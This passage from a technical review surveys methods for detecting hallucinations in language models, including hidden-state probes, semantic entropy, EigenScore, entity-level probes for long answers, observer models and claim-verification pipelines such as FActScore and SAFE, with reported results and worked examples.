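| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last generated token to the exact answer raised the AUC by as much as 0.18 with the same type of classifier. For Llama 3 on trivia, however, the best probe was only 0.04 better than output confidence, which requires no training.

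The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. Middle and later layers usually worked best. Bhatnagar and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the last layers discard information about confidence because choosing the next token does not require it.

A probe that reads hidden states at the exact answer needs that answer to be located first. Orgad and colleagues had a language model extract it from each response, which adds back some of the computation that probes are supposed to avoid. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead trains the detector and the token selection together. *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025) avoids the search by combining selected hidden-state values from the first and last steps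 of generation. None of these methods would be enough for a long answer with many separate claims, which needs a score for each token or entity.

### Semantic entropy and its probes

Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed the current form of the method, which Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, apply to N = 10 sampled answers. The entropy over the groups of answers with the same meaning is

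H = −Σ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ), with p(Cₖ) = nₖ/N

where nₖ is the number of answers in group Cₖ. A second model does the grouping by judging whether one answer implies another. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together because, as answers to the same question, each implies the other.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| Answer | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
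| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The groups have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.47, and the model would look much less certain than it is. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, log 10, or about 2.30.

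The main drawback is that sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much computation as writing one. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a single pass. For each training question, they generated one answer and saved a hidden state, then sampled ten more answers and computed their entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. In use, the probe needs only the hidden state, which can even be taken from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

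Kossen and colleagues found that the probe was somewhat less accurate than sampling, which takes more computation. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later paper that builds on the technique, reports a loss of about 10% of precision. However, the probe can be trained on questions without known answers. Kossen and colleagues also found that these probes performed better on new tasks than probes trained on correctness.

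When labels from the same dataset are available, a probe trained on correctness can beat full semantic entropy. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two on three models and four question sets. Their probe, a small neural network that read the question and answer at a middle layer, had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for semantic entropy, and was ahead in all 12 combinations. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of the same kind and because they reported the best layer for each combination. Still, the results suggest that hidden states contain information about errors that can't be obtained from how much the model's answers vary. This fits the earlier finding that probes catch some errors that a model repeats in every sample.

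### The spread of hidden states

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, also sampled ten answers, but they measured disagreement in the hidden states, without a second model to compare meanings. They took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer and computed the covariance matrix C, which records how similar each pair of answers is. Their EigenScore is

E = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (1/K) Σ log λᵢ

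where K is the number of answers, I is the identity matrix, α is a small constant (0.001), and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C + αI. The eigenvalues measure how far the answers spread in independent directions. If the answers are nearly identical, most eigenvalues are close to zero and their logarithms are very negative, so a higher score indicates more disagreement.

For two answers, each with variance 1 and with correlation r between them, the eigenvalues of C are 1 + r and 1 − r. The score is about 0 when the answers are unrelated (r = 0) and about −1.9 when r = 0.99. The constant α keeps the score finite when the answers are identical, because log 0 is undefined.

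Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question sets, using three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On three of the sets, EigenScore had a higher AUC than every alternative they tried. It beat a measure of word overlap between the answers by up to 0.056 on one set and 0.089 on another. On the fourth set, TriviaQA, where most answers have one or two words, the average token probability of a single answer worked best. They did not test semantic entropy, so the results do not establish that measuring disagreement in hidden states works better than measuring it in the text.

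Like semantic entropy, EigenScore gives a low score to an error that the model repeats every time. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by cutting off the highest and lowest 0.2% of values for each coordinate in the second-to-last layer during generation. This makes the model less confident and its answers more varied, but it also changes the text that the detector is checking. *D-Score* (2026) uses changes in the hidden states over a single pass instead of sampling, again without a trained classifier.

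### Detection before the first answer token

A detector that uses only the question can predict an error before the model writes it. The system could then search for evidence or pass the question to a stronger model without first generating a bad answer. Two methods from 2026 are designed for this.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained a probe to predict the risk that a model will answer a question wrongly, since before generation there is no answer to label as right or wrong. They sampled ten answers to each training question and used the share of wrong ones as the target. Four wrong answers out of ten give a target of 0.4, whereas a label from a single answer would be 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues had trained on shares of correct answers in much the same way four years earlier, but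 later work mostly used single labels. The target is still noisy, because with a true risk of 0.4, the share in ten samples has a standard deviation of about 0.15.

They also let the probe learn which words of the question to read. It has a query vector q, gives each token j the weight

aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

and applies a logistic regression to the weighted average of the hidden states.

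They tested five models with up to about 9 billion parameters. AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), from 0.66 to 0.82 on Natural Questions (real search queries) and from 0.59 to 0.75 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Asking the model to rate its own confidence gave an AUC of 0.61 at best. Training on risks instead of single labels raised the AUC by about 0.03 on average, with no gain in two of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Weighting the tokens helped more, raising the AUC above a linear probe's by about 0.09 on average and 0.18 at most. But the linear probe averaged all tokens at the last layer, so part of this gain may come from using a better layer.

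*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined all the layers instead of choosing one. It trained a separate linear probe at every layer, each reading the last token of the prompt, and averaged their scores. Across 18 tests, the averaged score had a mean AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.875 for the single layer that did best on the training data. Learning a separate weight for each layer did not improve the result (0.896).

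HalluTracer had the highest AUC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, but only one of the four datasets, TruthfulQA, tested the model's own answers. Its questions invite common misconceptions. In the other three datasets, the prompt contains a finished statement and the probe classifies it as true or false, as SAPLMA does. HalluTracer's AUCs were 0.71 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 on the supplied statements. Its lead over the next-best method on TruthfulQA was at most 0.04, about the size of the variation between test splits.

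Several studies measured how much a probe gains from seeing the answer:

| Study | Model and questions | AUC before the answer | AUC with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7b, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.74 |
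| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Some of this gap is unavoidable when the model samples its answers. A probe that reads only the question must give the same score to every answer to that question, right or wrong. If a model has a 10% risk of error on half of its questions and a 60% risk on the other half, a probe that estimated every risk exactly would still have an AUC of only 0.77. A low AUC before generation therefore does not always mean that the probe is poor.

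### The signal as a shift in the mean

Researchers have built increasingly elaborate probes, and Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that much of this complexity is unnecessary. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply both factual and hallucinated responses. For each, they computed the average hidden state of the factual responses, μ₀, and of the hallucinated ones, μ₁. The difference

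δ = μ₁ − μ₀

is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the simplest possible detector scores a response by δ·h, how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

| Detector | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means alone | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression without regularization | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with strong regularization | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |
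| SAPLMA's neural network | 0.919 |

The difference of means does well, but clearly less well than logistic regression. Some coordinates vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth, such as topic, and the score δ·h includes all of that noise. Logistic regression can give those coordinates less weight. Lee and colleagues estimate that accounting for this kind of correlated variation closes about 73% of the gap between the two methods.

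The fall to chance after removing δ follows almost automatically from the mathematics, so it is little evidence for simple probes. When two groups have the same mean, the best-fitting logistic regression has all its weights at zero, whatever else distinguishes the groups, so any dataset would give this result. Better evidence is that a neural network trained on the same hidden states came within 0.002 of regularized logistic regression in all nine combinations, and none of 12 more complex designs beat it. Averaging the five best layers raised the AUC only from 0.952 to 0.954.

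The conclusion holds for answers that someone else wrote. Lee and colleagues ran a small check on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had generated itself. A probe for this model had an AUC of 0.943 on supplied answers to TruthfulQA. The direction δ from those supplied answers had an AUC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, slightly worse than guessing. The direction that separated right from wrong in the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to δ.

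This check leaves open whether a simple probe would work on generated answers if it were trained on them. Orgad and colleagues got AUCs of up to 0.95 on such answers with linear probes. However, Salehmohamed and colleagues found that probes with attention across layers and tokens did better than simpler networks on answers generated by LLaMA-2-7B. Their simplest network may have done worse because it averaged all tokens and layers together, which diluted the signal. A linear probe at a well-chosen token and layer is probably the right baseline for more complex designs.

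### What tests on the same dataset can establish

A held-out test shows that hidden states contain information that predicts errors on one kind of question. Simple controls can rule out some trivial explanations. Lee and colleagues found that response length alone predicted errors with an AUC of at most 0.61, and that probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's tests, question length also had almost no predictive value.

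Such a test cannot show that the probe detects falsehood. Suppose a model gets most dates wrong and most capitals right, so that 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones are dates. A probe that only recognizes questions about dates would have an AUC of 0.80, even though it could not tell a right date from a wrong one. Holding out questions at random would not reveal the problem, because the held-out questions have the same mix of dates and capitals.

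Azaria and Mitchell tested on an unseen topic, which is a stricter check, but most of their topics shared the same sentence patterns. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) re-tested SAPLMA on altered versions of statements and attributed SAPLMA's success partly to superficial resemblance. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes carried over only between tasks that require similar skills.

AUCs from different papers are hard to compare. Bhatnagar and colleagues got 0.83 when they probed Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions before it answered, while Miftakhova and Zaytsev got 0.71 with the same model and dataset, also before the answer. The two studies used different probes, but they also selected questions, labelled answers and chose layers differently. If a new method beats a published AUC by 0.05, any of these differences could be the reason.

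Label errors also limit the measured AUC. If half of the answers are wrong and the grader mislabels 5% of each kind at random, a perfect detector would score only 0.95. Systematic errors are worse because a probe can raise its score by learning them. If the grader rejects correct answers that use unusual wording, a probe that flags unusual wording will look accurate. People would have to check a sample of the labels by hand to find such errors.

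## Experiments that flag invented details in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false details, so a detector needs to point to the false ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to do this as the model writes. Their best probe caught about 72% of the hallucinated details in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. The probes did much better than semantic entropy, but Obeso and colleagues still consider them too unreliable for production. The probes work almost as well when a different model reads the finished text, so much of what they detect is probably not the writing model's own uncertainty.

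### Why one label per answer is not enough

If 5% of details were false, independently of each other, about half of all answers with 14 details would contain an error. Labeling the whole answer "contains an error" would not show the reader which detail to check. The label is also a poor training signal, because most tokens in such an answer are correct.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) measured how much worse detectors perform on long answers. The long answers had a median length of about 740 tokens. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked details lacked support, so an answer with one invented court case among 14 details counts as factual. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

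| Detector | Short trivia answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| SAPLMA | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The first three detectors read a single position and lose most of their accuracy. The last two compute learned features for every token, then take either the average or the maximum of each feature across the answer. With the maximum, one feature's value can come from a date in the first paragraph and another's from a name in the last. This helps, but an AUC of 0.74 is still modest, and these detectors still give only one score for the whole answer.

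### Labelling each detail

To train a probe that scores individual details, Obeso and colleagues needed long answers with each detail labeled. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and built a set about ten times larger, LongFact++. Most of the new prompts are questions about 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts behind landmark US court cases. Less famous cases were of little use because the models often refused to answer. Each question ended with a request for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which probably produces more errors than ordinary use.

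Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then extracted the entity spans from each answer, searched for evidence on each span, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A span had to be correct in its sentence, so a real person in the wrong role counted as an error. The labelling model sometimes hallucinated and commented on text that was not in the answer, so Obeso and colleagues discarded every span they could not match to the original text.

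In the probe's training data, details marked "Insufficient Information" were labeled as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can get the same label as an invented one. This may teach the probe to flag obscure details.

### The probe and its training

The probe is the usual logistic regression, but it gives each token i a score pᵢ, computed from the token's hidden state at a layer 95% of the way through the model. An entity span's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens.

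The training labels apply to whole spans, but often only part of a span is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". A loss that treats each token separately would penalize the probe for giving "born" a low score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ·BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

- BCE is the same penalty for confident mistakes as in logistic regression.
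- The first sum runs over all tokens. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside labelled spans and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens belong to no span.
- The second sum runs over spans and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.
- ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

Suppose a hallucinated span has three tokens with scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first term adds 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, mostly for the two harmless tokens. The second term adds only 0.11, because one high score is enough to flag the span. If the span were correct, the second term would add 2.30, because the high score would be a false alarm. Training starts with the first term, which gives the probe feedback on every token, and moves to the second so the probe can focus on the tokens that matter.

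Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix W of the language model frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, giving W + BA. Training changes only A and B, along with the probe. The model can then learn to produce hidden states that are easier to classify, but its text changes too. To limit this, they minimized

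L_total = (1 − λ)·L + λ·L_reg

where L_reg is a penalty on changed behaviour. They tried two penalties. One was the ordinary next-token training loss. The other was the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's.

The choice of penalty matters a lot. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

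| Probe | AUC on LongFact | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, model unchanged | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, KL divergence, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Obeso and colleagues used the third setting in most of their experiments, and it made the model's answers clearly worse. The KL penalty avoids this damage and lowers AUC by only 0.004, and they recommend it for practical use.

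### Results on Llama-3.3-70B

The researchers tested the probes on four kinds of text. HealthBench contains medical questions, MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems, and neither was in the training data. The first four rows give AUCs.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
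| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| LoRA probe, recall at a 10% false positive rate | 72% | 71% | 95% | 65% |

The lead over semantic entropy is large on long answers, but part of it may come from how the researchers measured semantic entropy for those answers. They cut the text just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. After "She was born in", a model could continue with a year or a city, and both could be right. Semantic entropy would then be high even though the model knows both facts.

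Asking the models directly whether a given sentence from their own answer contained a hallucination also worked poorly on long answers, where the AUC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia.

The TriviaQA figures probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the test kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five samples or wrongly in all five, which removes the borderline cases. Even so, on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92).

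The MATH result is more surprising because the probes were trained on names, dates and trivia answers. It suggests that they detect something broader than invented entities. However, each solution's score was the maximum over all its tokens, which tends to be higher for longer solutions. If harder problems lead to longer solutions, length could explain part of the result.

A detector's precision depends on what share of the details are false. In an answer with 40 details, 10 of them false, the LoRA probe would catch about seven and wrongly flag three. If only two of the 40 were false, it would catch one or two and wrongly flag about four.

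Because the method looks for invented entities, it can miss false claims about how real ones are related, such as a sentence that makes a real scientist a member of a real academy they never joined. The labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues list these relational errors as a main limitation. They also did not train the probes to find faithfulness errors.

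Others have since built on the method. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes for hallucinated entities as a training signal.

### How good the labels are

All the long-form figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, so Obeso and colleagues audited the labels. A person who checked 50 random spans agreed with 84% of the labels. Because the sample was so small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

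In a second check, they rewrote Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 factual errors and ran the labelling pipeline on the result. It found 729 of the errors (80.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Errors in real answers may be harder to find, since Wikipedia facts are easy to look up.

The pipeline's false alarms affect the reported AUCs more than its missed errors do. The pipeline correctly labelled every span it extracted that contained an inserted error. The errors it missed were never extracted, so they are not part of the test. False alarms, however, put true details in the "hallucinated" group. If 20% of 1,000 details are false and the pipeline mislabels 15.8% of the 800 true ones, that group contains 200 false details and 126 true ones. A detector that was always right would have a measured AUC of only about 0.81.

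The probes scored higher than that. Either the labels are better on real answers or the probes have learned some of the pipeline's mistakes. Some evidence supports the first explanation. In Fujikawa and Sato's data, which use the same kind of labels, more than half of Llama-3.3-70B's answers had fewer than 10% of their details labeled unsupported. That would be unlikely if the pipeline wrongly flagged one true detail in six. The second explanation may also be partly right, particularly for obscure facts.

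People do not always agree on where a hallucination begins and ends. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, worked with three people's annotations of answers about images. Of the characters that at least one person marked as hallucinated, 80% to 86% were marked by only one. The problem is probably smaller for entity spans, because names and dates have clearer boundaries than descriptions of a picture.

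### Transfer and selective answering

Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes trained on short trivia answers, which are much cheaper to label than long answers, also work on long answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however much trivia they were trained on. The probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the trivia-trained probes on trivia. A plausible reason for the difference is that a trivia-trained probe has only learned to judge a token that someone has already identified as the answer, while a long answer contains many kinds of detail in many kinds of sentence.

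The probes also worked on text from other models. The researchers trained LoRA probes on five models and ran each model with its probe on the others' answers. AUCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers.

They then used the probe to decide when a model should stop answering. The test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models find hard. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped the answer and said "I don't know" instead. For Llama-3.3-70B with a threshold of 0.5, the reported rates work out as follows per 1,000 questions:

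| | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 761 | 212 | 549 | 28% |
| With probe | 191 | 96 | 95 | 50% |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones, and half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Obeso and colleagues conclude that a system using this method loses about half of its correct answers when it meaningfully reduces hallucinations, which makes the method impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. A user for whom errors are very harmful might still accept losing 116 correct answers to avoid 454 wrong ones, but the remaining answers would need a further check.

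### Scoring claims instead of tokens

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, took a different route. Their system works after the answer is complete:

1. The generator writes one long answer.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the answer into separate claims and rewrites each as a sentence that makes sense on its own.
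3. The generator or a smaller model reads each sentence.
4. A probe scores the sentence from the hidden state at its last token.

For example, a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin included the claim that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The probe gave this false claim a 48% probability of being true. Both the person and the academy are real, so the error is in the relation between them, which entity spans handle poorly. The drawbacks are that the probe evaluates the claim without its original context and that the system can't flag anything until the second model has split up the answer.

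The researchers trained probes on claims about a range of topics and tested them on biographies. AUC rose slowly with model size, from 0.73 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.76 for one with 405 billion. The probes did better than semantic entropy and about as well as the best sampling methods, which look for claims that recur across several answers. On the largest model, the probe needed roughly a hundredth as much computation as a method that samples ten extra answers.

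Han and colleagues' AUC of 0.76 is well below the 0.87 of Obeso and colleagues' linear probe, but the two are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues trained on at most about 4,500 claims and tested on a different kind of text, while Obeso and colleagues used around 25,000 labelled answers. Han and colleagues' method needs less computation than sampling, but token-level probes need even less because they require no second model and no extra pass.

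### A separate model as the reader

Two papers from October 2026 use an observer, a separate open model that reads the finished text, so that probes can be used with closed models. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) present this as new in *Grounding Probes*, but Obeso et al. and Han et al. had already tested probes on other models' text. Even so, *Grounding Probes* is the most thorough study of its kind for faithfulness errors.

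One experiment uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which six models answer from supplied passages and people have marked every unsupported span. An observer model processes the passages, question and answer in one pass. The detector averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduces the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression to produce one score for the whole answer.

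The AUC was 0.88 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one. These figures combine answers from all six generators, whose hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%, so a probe can raise its AUC by detecting which model wrote the text. Within single generators, the larger observer's AUC averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.81 on GPT-4. Leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the AUC by at most about 0.02.

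Asking the same observer whether any part of the answer was unsupported gave AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73, far worse than reading its hidden states. That comparison used a single untuned prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on the generators' own hidden states, so their results do not establish how much worse detection is with a separate observer.

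Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared an outside model with the generating model's own hidden states on the harder task of finding the exact token where a hallucination begins. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance is 0.005, the share of tokens that begin a hallucination. On text by Mistral-7B, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 reached 0.242, compared with 0.221 using Mistral's own hidden states.

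This is weak evidence that observers do better, and Gupta and Buscaldi call it preliminary. The test contained only 57 such tokens, and they trained each detector once. With their two simplest classifiers, Mistral's own hidden states gave the better result.

### The generator's uncertainty or the observer's knowledge

When a model writes that someone was born in Lyon, its hidden states could contain information that it gave Lyon and Paris similar probabilities, or that "born in Lyon" fits badly with what it has learned about this person. An observer model has no access to the generator's probabilities, but it can also have information that the claim fits badly with what it has learned about the person. Its own uncertainty about the next word may also resemble the generator's, because both models learned from similar text.

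Several results suggest that detection depends on what the model reading the text has learned. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, larger models were better detectors on every model's text, and all detectors did worse on text by larger models. They suggest that a larger model's text contains true facts that a smaller reader has not learned and cannot distinguish from inventions. The larger detectors also had more adapter parameters, which may explain part of their advantage. Han and colleagues used no adapters and also found that larger readers did better. On text by GPT-4o-mini, AUC rose from 0.62 with a 3-billion-parameter reader to 0.71 with a 405-billion-parameter one.

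The most direct test is *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The probes read only the question, so the results may not carry over fully to long answers. Across all questions, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage over another model's. This could be because the models fail on the same questions, since any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

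Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions and none on mathematics. So models seem to contain a little private information about what they can recall. On the trivia questions where models disagreed, the reported gains imply AUCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 for a probe on a model's own hidden states, even at the best layer.

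A third possibility is that probes pick up features visible in the text. An exact page number for an obscure article, for example, would make any reader suspicious. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes in the usual kind of test.

The same paper describes a task that rules out such surface cues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model reads a proposed final position that gives no hint of whether it is correct. A probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.70 for short paths, which the model could partly follow, but only 0.58 for paths too long for it to track.

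These results suggest that most of the signal in long answers comes from the text and the knowledge of the model reading it, while a smaller part is available only from the generator's internal states. Observers are therefore a reasonable option for developers working with closed models, and the best choice is probably the most knowledgeable open model they can afford to run. However, an observer will do poorly when the generator has more knowledge than it does, and it will miss falsehoods that both models have learned. Like the information limit in general, these weaknesses should affect faithfulness errors less, which may be why Rathmayr and colleagues gained only 0.015 in AUC from an observer almost five times as large.

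## Experiments with modules that check claims against evidence

A verifier can catch a confident falsehood that leaves no trace in the model's hidden states, if it finds contradicting evidence. In published tests, automatic verifiers agree with people on about 70% to 90% of claims. These figures probably overstate their accuracy, because most claims in these tests are true and a checker that accepted everything would also agree with people often. Well-known systems wrongly accept a third to two thirds of unsupported claims. Poor evidence seems to be the largest single cause of these errors.

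### Checking a short biography

Suppose a model writes: "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 14, 1943. He starred in Blade Runner. Ridley Scott directed the film." The date is wrong, since Ford was born on July 13, 1942. (Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered Ford's birth date in this way for an experiment in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*.) A typical pipeline has five steps:

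1. Split the text into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search for evidence about each claim.
4. Have a language model or a trained classifier judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts.

| Self-contained claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison Ford is American | Article on Ford | Supported |
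| Harrison Ford is an actor | Article on Ford | Supported |
| Harrison Ford was born on July 14, 1943 | Article on Ford gives July 13, 1942 | Contradicted |
| Harrison Ford starred in Blade Runner | Article on Ford | Supported |
| Ridley Scott directed Blade Runner | Article on the film | Supported |

Four of the five claims have support, so the biography scores 80%. If the pipeline had searched only the article on Ford, and that article did not name the film's director, the last claim would have no support and the score would be 60%. Many pipelines merge "contradicted" and "no evidence found" into one verdict, "not supported". This simplifies scoring, but the right action for a control module depends on which of the two applies.

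The rule for combining verdicts on individual claims matters more as answers get longer. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other, an answer with 35 true claims has an 83% chance of at least one false alarm. A system that withholds any answer containing a rejected claim would withhold most correct answers of that length.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced this way of scoring long answers. They define the score of a response as

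f = (number of claims that the source supports) / (number of claims)

and average it over all the responses in which the model did not decline to answer. They score claims instead of sentences because ChatGPT packed 4.4 pieces of information into an average sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

Min and colleagues first had people check biographies of 183 people, written by three AI systems, against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. InstructGPT, one of the three systems, split each biography into claims, and annotators could revise the split. The annotators found support for 42% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58% of those from ChatGPT and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Min and colleagues then automated the check by retrieving Wikipedia passages and asking a language model whether each claim was true. For each system, the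 best variant of the automatic check gave a percentage of supported claims within two points of the annotators' figure.

That figure concerns the average, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. A program that labelled claims at random would have been off by only about 8 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because roughly half of their claims were supported. Min and colleagues warn that the method is less reliable for individual claims, which a control module acts on.

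SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim to be self-contained, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim. Zhao and colleagues compared it with FActScore and with their own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single web search on claims that Wikipedia does not support. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies, and their majority vote served as the correct label.

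| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore's low figure comes mostly from its narrow source. A generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but it appears in Wikipedia's article on the film, not the one on Flaherty, so FActScore marked it as unsupported. FActScore also has no step for rewriting claims, so it can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" when the claim doesn't specify which film. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE does worse than BAFE despite its extra searches because many results are duplicates or snippets without enough context.

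### Later pipelines

Researchers have since tried to make the pipeline more efficient and accurate. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions. FIRE keeps searching for evidence until it can judge a claim. VeriFastScore collects evidence for each sentence, then extracts and judges all the claims in one pass.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to run the whole claim-checking process. It groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure about a group, and writes a short summary of the evidence to reuse for later claims. They compared it with earlier systems on a human-labeled benchmark. The table gives macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and a second one.

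| Verifier | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 65% | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 62% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 61% | 50% |
| FIRE | 38 | 69% | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72% | 42% |
| EAVer with an 8-billion-parameter model | 3 | 74% | 36% |

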